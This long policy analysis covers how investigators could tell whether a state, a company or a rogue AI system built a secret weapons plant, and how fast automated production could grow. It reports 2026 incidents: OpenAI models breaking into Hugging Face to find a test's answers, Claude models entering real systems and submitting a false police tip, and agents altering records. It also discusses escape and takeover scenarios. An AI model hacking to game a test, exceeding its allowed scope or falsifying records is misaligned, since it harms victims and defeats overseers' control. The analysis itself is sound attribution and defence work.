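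In the first turn, every group discussed who was responsible, because the answer would determine how the United States should treat China. If China had attacked, the players would consider it an act of war and want to respond before China could move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had attacked, they would want a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI system had attacked, they would need China's help very quickly to lock down networks and stop the system from spreading. Smith and colleagues report that the players saw these responses as mutually exclusive, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

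An automated weapons factory discovered in China would create a similar problem. If an AI system had built it without the Chinese government's knowledge, the Americans would want to tell the government everything they knew so that it could close the factory. If the government had ordered the factory, the same message would mainly reveal how the Americans had found it.

The players thought some actions were right whether or not China was responsible. They would strengthen the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolate data centres that the attacker might have entered, and plan how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. But they worried about the economic and social effects of emergency measures, and they doubted that the government could shut down so many machines at once.

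The players also wanted a reliable way to find out where AI agents had come from or who owned them, and a way to tell an accident from an intentional attack. Some wanted the government to be able to capture a copy of an AI system and study it quickly. Much of the expertise is in private companies, so they suggested partnerships with AI developers. The government would also need information from the owners of the affected networks. Once the players knew they were facing a rogue AI system, they wanted to understand its motives and wished somebody had already set up a private channel to Beijing for discussing such a threat.

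The exercise tested people's judgement, not how likely such an attack is. Smith and colleagues chose a loss-of-control scenario because the harm could be very large. The second briefing told the players whether people or an AI system was behind the attack, but a real government would have to work that out itself, possibly while under attack. The players said that uncertainty about further attacks would make them favour more aggressive responses, so a government might be tempted to strike before it knew who was responsible.

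Other exercises have run into similar difficulties. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes one in Washington that began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory, then added signs of foreign interference. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was no plan or manual for any of it.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the exercises, criminals were misusing a fictional AI model whose developer had government backing. The officials had no trustworthy way to assess the model themselves, so they relied on what the developer chose to share. If the model had been running a weapons plant, the developer could have been both the main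 source of evidence and a suspect.

### Evidence about who decided

Investigators who prove that an AI system did the work would still need other evidence to show whether it acted alone. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* describes an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations in which an AI model ran most of the intrusions from start to finish. Anthropic, which made the model, assessed that a Chinese state-sponsored group was behind the campaign. By contrast, in July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, with apparently no malicious person behind the attack and nobody directing each step, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026).

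| Evidence | If people ordered the weapons | If an AI system acted alone |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets and authorisations | A budget, permit or signed order covers the weapons | The papers cover another product, or there are none |
| Orders and payments | The money came from a ministry, company or private backer | The AI system earned, stole or diverted the money |
| Access logs | People logged in and approved the main steps | Nobody approved the switch to weapons |
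| Model identity | The AI system was working on its owner's instructions | Nobody admits to running it, or it was acting against its instructions |
| Staff testimony | Workers met the people giving the orders | Workers dealt with their employer only online |
| Behaviour after a stop order | Production stops when the right person orders it | Production continues or moves elsewhere |

A signed order would be the most direct evidence that people decided to start production, but governments hide and sometimes destroy such documents. In 1986 John Poindexter, the American national security adviser, tore up a paper in which President Reagan had retroactively approved the CIA's part in a secret arms shipment to Iran. An investigator who later searched the files and found no such paper could have concluded that officials had acted without the president's approval.

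Even a genuine signature doesn't prove that an official decided to order the weapons. An AI system that prepared a ministry's paperwork could put a weapons order among hundreds of routine ones, and a busy official might sign it without reading it.

Payments usually lead to a person, because banks ask for a named account holder. But that person may only be renting out their name, and a shell firm, which exists mainly on paper, can put several more names between the buyer and the seller. Companies already let software reorder parts, so a purchase by an AI agent is not suspicious in itself. A person who wanted to stay hidden might use AI agents for this reason.

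Access logs could show who approved a change in production and when. But many companies delete old logs, and whoever controls a system can often edit them. In its case studies of misbehaviour, Anthropic has described AI agents altering records. Investigators would do better to compare the plant's logs with records held by others, such as a motor supplier's order book and the electricity company's meter readings, because a forger would have to change all of them consistently.

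Investigators may know that an AI system carried out an operation without knowing which model it used. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which the company published while it was still investigating, states that an autonomous AI agent system carried out the intrusion. The company did not know which model the agents used. It could have been a model running on an AI company's servers or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately.

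Even when investigators can name the model, its country of origin is weak evidence of who is using it. Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but safety rules blocked the work, so they switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China. A Chinese AI system seen handling attack data on Hugging Face's servers that week would therefore have been the one the defenders were using.

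Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a way to trace an agent to the account behind it. They point out that the evidence is split. The victim can see what the agent does but not whose account it uses, while the company hosting the model can see the account but not what the agent does in the outside world. Their method connects the two:

1. An authorised body, such as the police, puts a distinctive marker where the agent will read it. It might be a reference code that appears nowhere else.
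2. The agent passes the text containing the marker to the AI model that it relies on.
3. The authorised body gives the marker and a narrow range of times to the company hosting the model.
4. The company searches its logs for the marker and finds the account.

Simple markers of this kind worked almost every time in tests where nobody was trying to evade detection. To counter operators who might have incoming text reworded, Chocron and colleagues developed markers based on the content the agent needs for its task, so that removing the marker also makes the agent worse at its job.

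The method would suit an investigation of a weapons plant that bought its parts through AI agents. A motor supplier working with the police could put a unique code in a price quotation, and the police could then ask AI companies to search their logs for it. A match would identify the account paying for the agent, but it would not show whether the account's owner had asked for weapons or whether somebody had stolen the account. The companies would also have to search before they deleted their logs. The method does not cover agents whose models run entirely on the operator's own computers, so it would miss an AI system that had copied itself to private servers, or a government that was careful to use only its own machines.

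Staff could be excellent witnesses, but they might know as little as the job applicants at Alabuga did. A technician hired by email could sincerely describe a manager who did not exist. Others might lie. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American government relied on an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had made up a convincingly detailed account of mobile biological weapons laboratories.

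A stop order lets a government create evidence instead of searching for it. If the owner orders the plant to close and it keeps running, somebody or something is disobeying. But a government could order a halt in public and cancel it in private, and an AI system that wanted to avoid suspicion could stop at once and start again somewhere else. It would be more informative to cut the plant's power and see whether anyone kept ordering motors. Neither test can happen until a person with authority over the plant is suspicious enough to order it.

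According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a US bill introduced in July 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require large AI developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models when the Secretary of Homeland Security orders it, and to report any sabotage of a shutdown instruction outside structured testing. Such reports would help investigators if a developer hosted the model that ran a factory, but would be of little use if the factory ran its own copy.

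### A worked example

In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a collection of articles first written for the CIA, Heuer (1999) uses the term "diagnosticity" for how well a piece of evidence separates one explanation from another. A fever shows that a patient is ill, but it has little diagnosticity because many illnesses cause fever. In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer advises intelligence analysts to draw a grid with the possible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, then look for the items that help most in choosing between the explanations.

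Bayes' rule does the same thing with numbers. An analyst gives each explanation a starting probability, multiplies it by how likely the new evidence would be if that explanation were true, and rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent.

Suppose investigators find a secret plant making armed drones. A state may have ordered it, a company may have built it without any government's approval, or an AI system may have acted alone. Before looking inside, the investigators give these explanations probabilities of 90, 8 and 2 per cent. The numbers are invented, and 2 per cent may be too high, since no case of an AI system doing this alone has been confirmed.

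They first learn that the plant has very few workers. An automated plant would have few workers whoever was behind it, so this evidence is equally likely under all three explanations and does not change their probabilities. This matters because the lack of workers would probably alarm the public most.

Next, they search for an authorisation and find none. They estimate the chance of this at 0.2 if a state ordered the plant, since states sometimes hide their approvals, 0.6 if a company acted without approval, since it might have obtained a permit on false grounds, and 0.9 if an AI system acted alone. The multiplication gives:

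- **State:** 0.90 × 0.2 = 0.180
- **Company:** 0.08 × 0.6 = 0.048
- **AI system:** 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018

These add up to 0.246. Dividing each by that total gives 73, 20 and 7 per cent.

Finally, they discover that AI agents ordered the parts through shell firms. They put the chance of finding this at 0.1 if a state was behind the production, 0.2 if a company was, and 0.6 if an AI system acted alone, then repeat the calculation.

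| | State | Company | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| The plant has few workers | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Nobody can find an authorisation | 73% | 20% | 7% |
| AI agents ordered parts through shell firms | 47% | 25% | 28% |

The probability that an AI system acted alone has risen fourteenfold, but it is still much more likely that people ordered the weapons. To raise that probability to 90 per cent, the investigators would need further evidence that was about 23 times as likely if the AI system had acted alone as if people had ordered the weapons. Evidence that the factory resisted its legal owner's attempts to close it might be almost that strong.

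The result depends heavily on the starting probabilities. If the investigators had initially put the probability that the AI system was responsible at 0.2 per cent, and added the difference to the state's probability, the same evidence would have left the AI system below 4 per cent. Two honest analysts who agreed on the evidence could therefore advise their governments differently because they started from different probabilities.

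The calculation also treats the missing authorisation and the shell firms as separate clues, although a state that hides its approvals would probably hide its purchases too. Suppose the chance of finding AI agents and shell firms is 0.3 instead of 0.1 for a state that has already concealed its authorisation. The AI system's final probability then falls from 28 to about 15 per cent, and the state's stays at about 73. Investigators who ignored this link would count the same secrecy twice and be too quick to blame the AI system.

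The three explanations can overlap. For example, a state might order a thousand drones and an AI system might make ten thousand. Investigators would then do better to ask who decided to make the extra nine thousand, and run the calculation for those alone.

### How long attribution took in 2026

Several incidents in 2026, none involving weapons, show how long it can take to connect an AI system's unwanted actions with the company running it. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) gives the dates for the Hugging Face case. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives them for three cases in which its model Claude entered other organisations' systems during tests, and SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* covers another. CBS News' *Philadelphia police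 says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* gives the dates of a false tip to the police.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company found it | When others learned whose AI it was | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models in Hugging Face's systems | 9–13 July | About 18–19 July | 21 July | 12 days |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 81 days |
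| Claude in three organisations' systems | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | Three to four months for the earliest |
| Claude in a fourth organisation's system | January | After the July review | September | About eight months |

The Hugging Face case was the quickest because the victim noticed. The company announced the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Chocron and colleagues note that the attack traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify OpenAI. The source became clear only when the two companies' separate investigations were connected.

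The intruder's browsing gave one odd clue about its motive. Hugging Face's chief science officer, Thomas Wolf, told the Wall Street Journal that it was looking through cybersecurity datasets, not for anything a human thief could sell (Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*). The models turned out to be looking for the answers to a test that OpenAI had set them. Investigators at a weapons plant might similarly find a clue in products that no army or criminal would want, though they could easily infer too much from it.

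In the other cases, the people affected had noticed nothing unusual. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not detected Claude's activity. The Philadelphia police did not know about the false tip about an unsolved murder until Anthropic told them. They then found it in their website's records, marked as spam, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026).

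Most of the delay came before anyone searched the logs, which had been available all along. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and by the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. But that review missed the January case, which emerged only after the company widened its search, so even an organisation with its own records and a good reason to search them can miss an incident.

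Working out why an AI system acted can take longer still. Anthropic at first considered the July cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. People had told Claude to attack a target in what they said was a simulation, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a contractor left real systems within reach. So people had ordered an attack, but not on the real victims. One model carried on after recognising that the systems were real, and another stopped. Anthropic also began discussing an independent review with METR, which would let outsiders check its explanation.

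The false police tip is harder to interpret. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. In the tip, it wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. Its instructions ruled out some actions but did not forbid it to submit forms. Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample content, not trying to deceive anyone, but says this view may change, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Anthropic had a complete transcript of the model's actions, yet nearly three months later it could give only a tentative account of the motive.

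Anthropic included the tip in a wider report, published on 9 October, about unintended actions on outside websites, including government sites. The company described most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning Claude tried to finish a task when it should have stopped, and called the real-world impact minimal. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". On the same day as the report, the Trump administration said it would require AI companies to notify the parties affected by such incidents, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. A duty to notify could shorten the nine days between Anthropic's discovery of the tip and its call to the police, but would not affect the 72 days before the discovery.

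Outsiders without a company's records can often get only part of the answer. The Insider's Russian-language report *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* says the research laboratory Transluce observed a crude, failed attack on the US Department of Education's website by agents "presumably" connected to OpenAI.

Deciding whether a company is at fault takes longer than identifying it. OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about their incidents before announcing them in July, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission therefore knew from the start whose models were involved. It asked both companies for more information in October, and on 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open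 formal proceedings that month or in January. Publicly, the Commission said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. One difficulty is that the EU's AI Act has exemptions for research, although people familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks.

These cases were all easy in one respect, because the companies kept records and admitted what had happened. A government hiding an arms programme would not, and a hostile AI system might destroy the records. But a weapons plant has to buy parts and ship products for months, while the intrusion into Hugging Face was over in four days. Investigators would therefore have more time and more physical evidence, if they had noticed the plant.

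### Blaming the wrong party

A government caught with a secret arsenal could say that its AI system had built it. States accused of using force illegally have often made similar excuses, blaming the harm on a misunderstanding or an operational error, but courts look mainly at objective facts such as the scale and effects of an attack (International Law Blog, 2026). The rules on state responsibility would probably do little to protect a government that had put an AI system in charge of a state arsenal. Blaming the AI system could still bring large political benefits, since the players in RAND's exercise wanted to cooperate with China if an AI system was to blame.

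A state could also fake evidence that an AI system acted alone. In the worked example, two clues pointed towards an AI system, and a ministry could produce both by keeping its orders off paper and having AI agents buy the parts through shell firms. An investigator should therefore include the chance of deception when estimating how likely each clue would be if a state were responsible. This would raise those estimates and make the clues less useful for distinguishing a state from an AI system.

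A better test would be what the government did next. A government that had lost control of a plant should want to shut it, let foreign experts copy the AI system and its logs, and destroy the weapons. Destroying the weapons is the hardest of these to fake, because a government that had ordered them would presumably want to keep them. An innocent government might still refuse to admit foreign experts, for fear of exposing other military secrets. It might also be tempted to keep weapons it had never asked for. If it did, it would have adopted the AI system's decision as its own, and who first made that decision would matter much less.

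Companies have a similar motive. An executive who had approved an illegal sale could blame the purchasing software. An AI developer could call a dangerous flaw in its model a configuration error, or a configuration error a flaw in the model, depending on which was less damaging to admit. These motives are a good reason for independent access to the records.

The opposite mistake, blaming a state for what an AI system did, is more natural because states have built nearly all the world's arsenals and any sensible analyst suspects them first. The worked example has the same bias, so investigators with those two clues would have thought a state the most likely culprit even if an AI system had acted alone.

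An AI system might also pose as a state. It could order parts in a ministry's name, rent servers in the country it wanted to implicate, or copy the methods of a known government hacking group. Even if it weren't trying to deceive anyone, it could leave a trail through whichever countries had cheap servers and willing suppliers.

People have already made this kind of mistake with human intruders. In February 1998, as the United States prepared for possible air strikes on Iraq, somebody broke into computers at American military bases. Some of the traffic came through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, and officials suspected Iraq. Within weeks, investigators had traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli.

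A wrong guess could be more dangerous when the intruder is an AI agent that a government had deployed. An article in Just Security warns that AI agents carrying out cyber operations for a government could cause a dangerous escalation if they escaped its control. The victim would correctly identify the country the agents belonged to but wrongly conclude that someone there had ordered the attack. The accused government might not know that its agents were responsible. OpenAI's staff reportedly began to see signs that their models were responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion only after Hugging Face had announced it, so for several days OpenAI could have sincerely denied involvement and been wrong.

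## How much time would a warning give, and what could be done with it?

Tracing an AI system's unwanted actions to its owner took between 12 days and about eight months in the incidents of 2026. Whether a government could spend that long investigating a secret weapons plant would depend on how quickly the plant's output was growing. The government would probably have more than a year before it was too late to counter a build-up of humanoid robots, but it might have only months if the plant made small drones.

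### How fast the world can make robots

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated the world's output of five kinds of robot for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends.

| Kind of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | about 8 years |
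| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |

The figure for humanoids is the least reliable guide to the future, because customers mostly buy humanoids for research or marketing, and output can easily double when it starts from a few hundred.

Production can grow much faster in an emergency. American fighter production grew 1.25-fold a year before the country mobilised for the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year afterwards. Denain and Rivière estimate that a similar surge in demand today would double drone output every 10 to 16 months. Ukraine has kept up roughly this pace since 2025, with people doing much of the assembly by hand.

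Humanoids and four-legged robots need proper factories. With unlimited money, a company could build one in China in six to nine months, although 10 to 12 is more usual. In most Western countries it would take two years or more. Converting an American car plant would take six to ten months. Output could not rise far above its current trend until the first new factories opened, so outsiders would have until then to notice the construction and work out what it was for.

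The other limit is the supply of precision gearboxes, which turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement a joint needs. The world makes about three million of one important type each year. A simple humanoid needs six of them, so the whole supply would be enough for at most 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times as many as were made in 2025. Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged, gearbox makers could expand enough to supply between 5 and 15 million humanoids a year by 2030.

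Drones largely avoid both limits. A quadcopter's motors turn its propellers directly, without precision gearboxes, and Ukrainian makers increased production without purpose-built plants. Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, the world could be making 100 to 200 million drones a year by the end of 2030, compared with 1.5 to 3 million humanoids. They consider both forecasts clearly within reach and think higher figures are possible.

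Warning time therefore depends on the weapon. A government that wanted humanoid soldiers would have to wait for buildings and gearboxes, while one that wanted quadcopters could start in rented rooms as soon as it had parts. Gearbox orders could reveal an automated drone factory, but not an arsenal that people assembled by hand.

Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories, and they mostly set aside the possibility of robots building more robots. The much faster forecasts are based on that possibility.

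### How fast an automated economy could grow

Binder uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. The American government's tables for 2017 cover 402 industries. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, shows how much electricity, ore and machining goes into a dollar's worth of aluminium. Other tables show how much equipment each industry owns and how quickly it wears out. Binder adds the cost of the robots and computers that would replace workers, then calculates the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together if they reinvested everything they made.

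Suppose an economy has one industry, whose machines cost $1 million, make $1.8 million worth of goods a year and use up $800,000 in materials and repairs. The remaining $1 million buys a second set of machines, so capacity doubles in a year. With 402 industries, Binder also has to find the mix that lets them all grow at the same rate. That mix has much more machinery and metal production and fewer consumer goods and services than today's economy. Nobody invests like this today because there would be no workers to run the extra machines.

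In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, Binder estimates a doubling time of nine months to 1.2 years, depending on how many hours a week the factories run. This allows for construction delays and mining poorer ores. If people consumed part of the output instead of reinvesting it all, doubling would take 1.2 to 2.2 years.

Those figures describe an economy that already has the right mix of industries. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* starts from today's economy and finds that energy output would take about four to five years to double once and a little over two more to double again. Machinery and metal production would double within months, because the United States now makes little of either relative to what rapid growth would need. Arms makers also need machinery and metal, so an observer who waited for a country's electricity output to jump could miss the first years of a build-up.

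Binder also considers what would happen if factories changed their methods to suit cheap robot labour. A steel mill from 1947 needed many more workers than a modern one but less machinery, which would be an advantage if robots did the work. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, such changes cut the doubling time to between four and eight months without any new technology.

Construction time matters more as growth speeds up. Suppose machines make *k* times their own value in new machines each year, and each new machine takes *τ* years to build and install. The growth rate *g* then satisfies *g* = *k*e^(−*gτ*). If *k* is 2, the number of machines doubles about every four months when new machines start work at once, and about every seven months when each takes six months to build and install.

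Davidson and Hadshar, writing for Forethought, also estimate about a year for the first doubling. Their estimate is partly based on how quickly a robot could pay for itself. A humanoid that cost $100,000 and did the work of six labourers, each earning $40,000 a year, would earn back its price in five months. But doubling the number of robots that quickly would mean building new factories in weeks. Allowing for this raises the estimate to one or two years, and cheap AI labour lowers it again to a year or less. The estimate is loose, and elsewhere in the same research note they put the first doublings at "a few years".

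They expect later doublings to be faster because people and AI systems learn to make things more cheaply as they make more. They think the growth rate would double after the number of robots had doubled between one and five times. The doubling time might eventually fall to days or weeks, they think, since fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, but machines that reproduced like that would have little in common with a robot arm.

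The agreement between Binder and Forethought is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting their other method, which compares a factory's yearly output with the cost of its equipment.

### If some jobs still need people

All these estimates of rapid growth assume that AI and robots can do every job that production requires. Economists have good reasons to doubt that this will happen soon. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model an economy in which every task is essential and none can easily replace another. Even if output from most tasks were unlimited, the slowest tasks, which they call "weak links", would hold back the total. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry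 has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060.

Binder replies that a few remaining human jobs would not stop growth for long. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. That is just over four doublings, enough for a country to go from 1 per cent of a rival's output to 20 per cent. This argument holds for a government that can reassign millions of workers, but not for the owner of a secret plant with a dozen technicians.

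Weak links in the wider economy may slow weapons production less than they slow economic growth. A shortage of nurses would slow an economy's growth without slowing its drone production, and wartime fighter production grew far faster than any economy has. A shortage of advanced chips would be more serious. One reader of Binder's first post thought chips could be the main bottleneck, because chip plants are complex and take a long time to expand. Binder doubts this because chips are a small share of all the equipment needed, but has not studied the question in detail.

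### A worked example

If a country makes 1 per cent as many weapons as its rival, and the rival's output stays the same, the country must increase its output 100-fold to catch up. That takes log₂(100), or about 6.6, doublings, which is about 6.6 years if output doubles every year.

If the rival notices the build-up when it reaches 10 per cent, output only has to grow another tenfold. That takes 3.3 doublings, so half the time has already passed.

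| How output grows | Time from 1% to 100% | Time left after detection at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 33 months, the recent trend for drones | 18 years | 9 years |
| Doubles every year | 6.6 years | 3.3 years |
| Doubles every six months | 3.3 years | 1.7 years |
| Doubles every month | 6.6 months | 3.3 months |
| First doubling takes a year; growth rate doubles after every three doublings | 3.8 years | 1.2 years |
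| First doubling takes a year; growth rate doubles after every doubling | 2 years | 10 weeks |

The last two rows use the range Davidson and Hadshar give for how quickly growth might accelerate. If growth accelerates, late detection leaves the rival much less time, because the remaining doublings are the fastest. In the last row, the rival has already lost 90 per cent of the time when the build-up reaches 10 per cent.

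Monthly doubling is an extreme assumption. Among the historical cases that Denain and Rivière compare most closely with robots, American synthetic rubber grew fastest. Its output grew 4.65-fold a year during the Second World War, doubling in just under five and a half months.

The rival could also gain time by expanding its own production. If the rival's output doubled every two years while the other country's doubled every year, the other country would need about 13 years to catch up.

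When the country's output caught up with its rival's, its arsenal would still be far smaller if the weapons lasted. With output doubling every year, the country would have made about 1.4 years' worth of weapons at its final rate, while the rival would have made 6.6 years' worth over the same period. If the weapons went out of date within months, as drones in Ukraine do, current output would matter more than the stockpile.

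A group planning a coup might need only a few thousand machines, which it could have before its output reached even 1 per cent of a large country's. This example therefore gives no reassurance to a government worried about its own generals.

Any time spent investigating reduces the time left to act. With monthly doubling and detection at 10 per cent, the rival has about 101 days. The false tip to the Philadelphia police took 81 days to trace, and an investigation of that length would leave about 20 days.

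### Choosing a response

Iklé (1960) argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that the risk of detection would deter a government only if it expected the consequences to outweigh its gains. Iklé, who later ran the American arms control agency, developed the point in a 1961 article that Roberts (2001) reconsiders in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*. The injured country could restore the military balance by building the weapons it had given up. Iklé thought this was too weak to deter cheating, because a cheat who got caught would be no worse off than if there had never been an agreement. He thought countries also had to be ready to accept heavier defence spending and a more intense arms race.

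A government could begin rearming, or strengthen its defences as RAND's players wanted to, without knowing who was responsible for a plant. Other responses require more knowledge, and the harm a mistake could do varies greatly.

| Response | What a government must know first | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Demand an explanation | Whose territory the plant is on | Embarrassment; the owner may learn how outsiders found the plant |
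| Inspect | Who has the authority to admit inspectors | Exposed trade secrets and a diplomatic quarrel |
| Cut off components | Who supplies the plant and through which buyers | Losses for civilian firms; trade retaliation |
| Cut off power | Which lines supply the plant and whether its host agrees | Blackouts in nearby homes and hospitals |
| Sabotage | What the plant makes and who controls it | Damage to a lawful business; retaliation |
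| Attack | What the plant makes, who ordered it and who is inside | Deaths, and possibly a war |

How sure a government should be before it responds depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A response is worthwhile if the probability that the suspicion is right is greater than *C*/(*B* + *C*), where *B* is the harm the response prevents if the suspicion is right and *C* is the harm it causes if the suspicion is wrong. If a mistaken attack would do as much harm as a justified one would prevent, the government should be more than 50 per cent sure. If a mistaken demand for an explanation would do only a twentieth of the harm that a justified one would prevent, 5 per cent is enough.

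In the worked example about attribution, the investigators concluded there was a 28 per cent probability that an AI system had acted alone. Under this rule, that probability would easily justify asking the host government about the plant, but it would not justify an attack that made sense only if the host government was innocent.

Demanding an explanation is quick and easy, and the answer can be evidence. An inspection could answer more questions, but the factory's owner can delay it. A three-week dispute over access would hardly matter if output doubled every year, but if it doubled every month, output would grow by about 60 per cent during the dispute.

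### What India learned from a photograph

In late 1995, American intelligence agencies saw signs that India was preparing a nuclear test at Pokhran. The American ambassador, Frank Wisner, showed a satellite photograph of the site to the Indian prime minister's principal secretary and warned against a test, according to the National Security Archive (2013), an American research organisation. Clark (2021) writes that Wisner showed the picture because Indian officials had asked why the United States suspected them.

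India did not test that winter, and many observers credited the American protest, according to Best (1998) in *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*. But Prime Minister Narasimha Rao may never have intended to test. State Department analysts thought it would be like him to let scientists prepare for a test without authorising one.

In May 1998, a new Indian government carried out several tests and took American intelligence by surprise. India had hidden its preparations much better this time, partly because of what it had learned in 1995. American analysts also failed to examine, in time, satellite pictures that could have given some warning.

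So the photograph may have helped to delay the tests by more than two years while making the next warning harder to get. Whether a similar trade-off would be worthwhile for a weapons plant depends on what the delay achieves. A real two-year halt would be valuable. If the owner only pretended to stop and moved production somewhere better hidden, output that doubled yearly would be four times as large after two years.

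Publishing a way of spotting weapons plants also risks showing their owners what to hide. Some signs are much easier to hide than others. An owner could easily leave netting off a factory roof, but if he read that analysts were counting motor orders, he would still need the motors, although he could split the orders among more buyers. A government could therefore publish the signs that are hard to hide and keep quiet about the rest.

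But secrecy also has a drawback. Iklé thought evidence of a violation had to strike the public as "authoritative and impartial", which is difficult if the government will not show it. One compromise would be to let a few trusted foreign laboratories examine the evidence without publishing it.

### Cutting off parts and power

Stopping deliveries of a scarce component could slow a build-up without killing anyone, and the supplier can resume them if the suspicion proves wrong. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that damaging one link can do great harm when the whole chain depends on it. Jones is worried about attacks on banks and laboratories, but a defender could use the same weakness against a robot factory that needs gearboxes.

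Stockpiles would delay the effect, but for less time if output was growing fast. Enough gearboxes for six months at today's rate of production would last less than two and a half months if the plant's output doubled every month.

An embargo also needs the countries that supply the parts to join it. Chinese and Japanese firms make many of the world's precision gearboxes, so a Western government could not easily stop a plant in China from buying them. Roberts observes that countries tend to do little about a violation that does not threaten them. East Asian governments showed little interest in Iraq's weapons, and Middle Eastern governments did little about North Korea's.

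Iklé expected sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on reckless ones. Threats of punishment might not deter a rogue AI system at all, but it would still need parts such as gearboxes, so physically denying it those parts could still work.

Cutting the electricity would work faster. A government could do this fairly easily to a plant on its own territory, as long as the plant has no generators. If the plant were abroad, the government would have to either persuade the host government to act or attack the host's grid. The host might agree readily if it had not known about the plant, which is another reason to ask for an explanation first.

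### Sabotage and attack

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that countries threaten to sabotage any AI project that comes close to giving a rival dominance, to deter one another from seeking it. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The proposal is about AI development, but a country could make the same threat against a rival's robot factories.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* argues that the limits countries would have to respect are unclear and hard to monitor, and questions whether sabotage could stop a rival's progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) imagines a case in which American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips, wrongly conclude that it is racing ahead, and order sabotage, when China was preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. A country that expected its rival to make such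 a mistake might decide to strike first.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned an AI lead into a lasting advantage. They think threats of sabotage are likely whether or not anyone endorses the idea, so governments should work on making them less dangerous. This is a reasonable argument for agreeing in advance what counts as a threat, but a poor one for acting on a satellite picture of a factory that might be making civilian products such as lawn mowers.

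Even a successful strike might delay a builder only briefly. Destroying half of its capacity sets it back by one doubling, which takes a year if output doubles yearly but only a month if it doubles monthly. Destroying 90 per cent sets it back by 3.3 doublings. These figures assume the builder can recover at the same pace, which it could not do if the strike destroyed something irreplaceable. There would probably be no such target if production were spread across a hundred small workshops.

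The American attack on the al-Shifa medicine factory in Khartoum shows how uncertain the evidence for a strike can be. In August 1998, after bombings at two American embassies in Africa, the United States destroyed the factory's production buildings with cruise missiles. American officials said there was "no doubt" that the factory was involved in making nerve gas, according to CBS News' *Sudan Plant*. Their evidence was a soil sample, taken secretly near the factory, containing EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX. Sudan said the factory made only medicines. *Analytical credibility* (Rouhi, 1999) reports that six months after the strike, the American government had still not released details of the chemical analysis.

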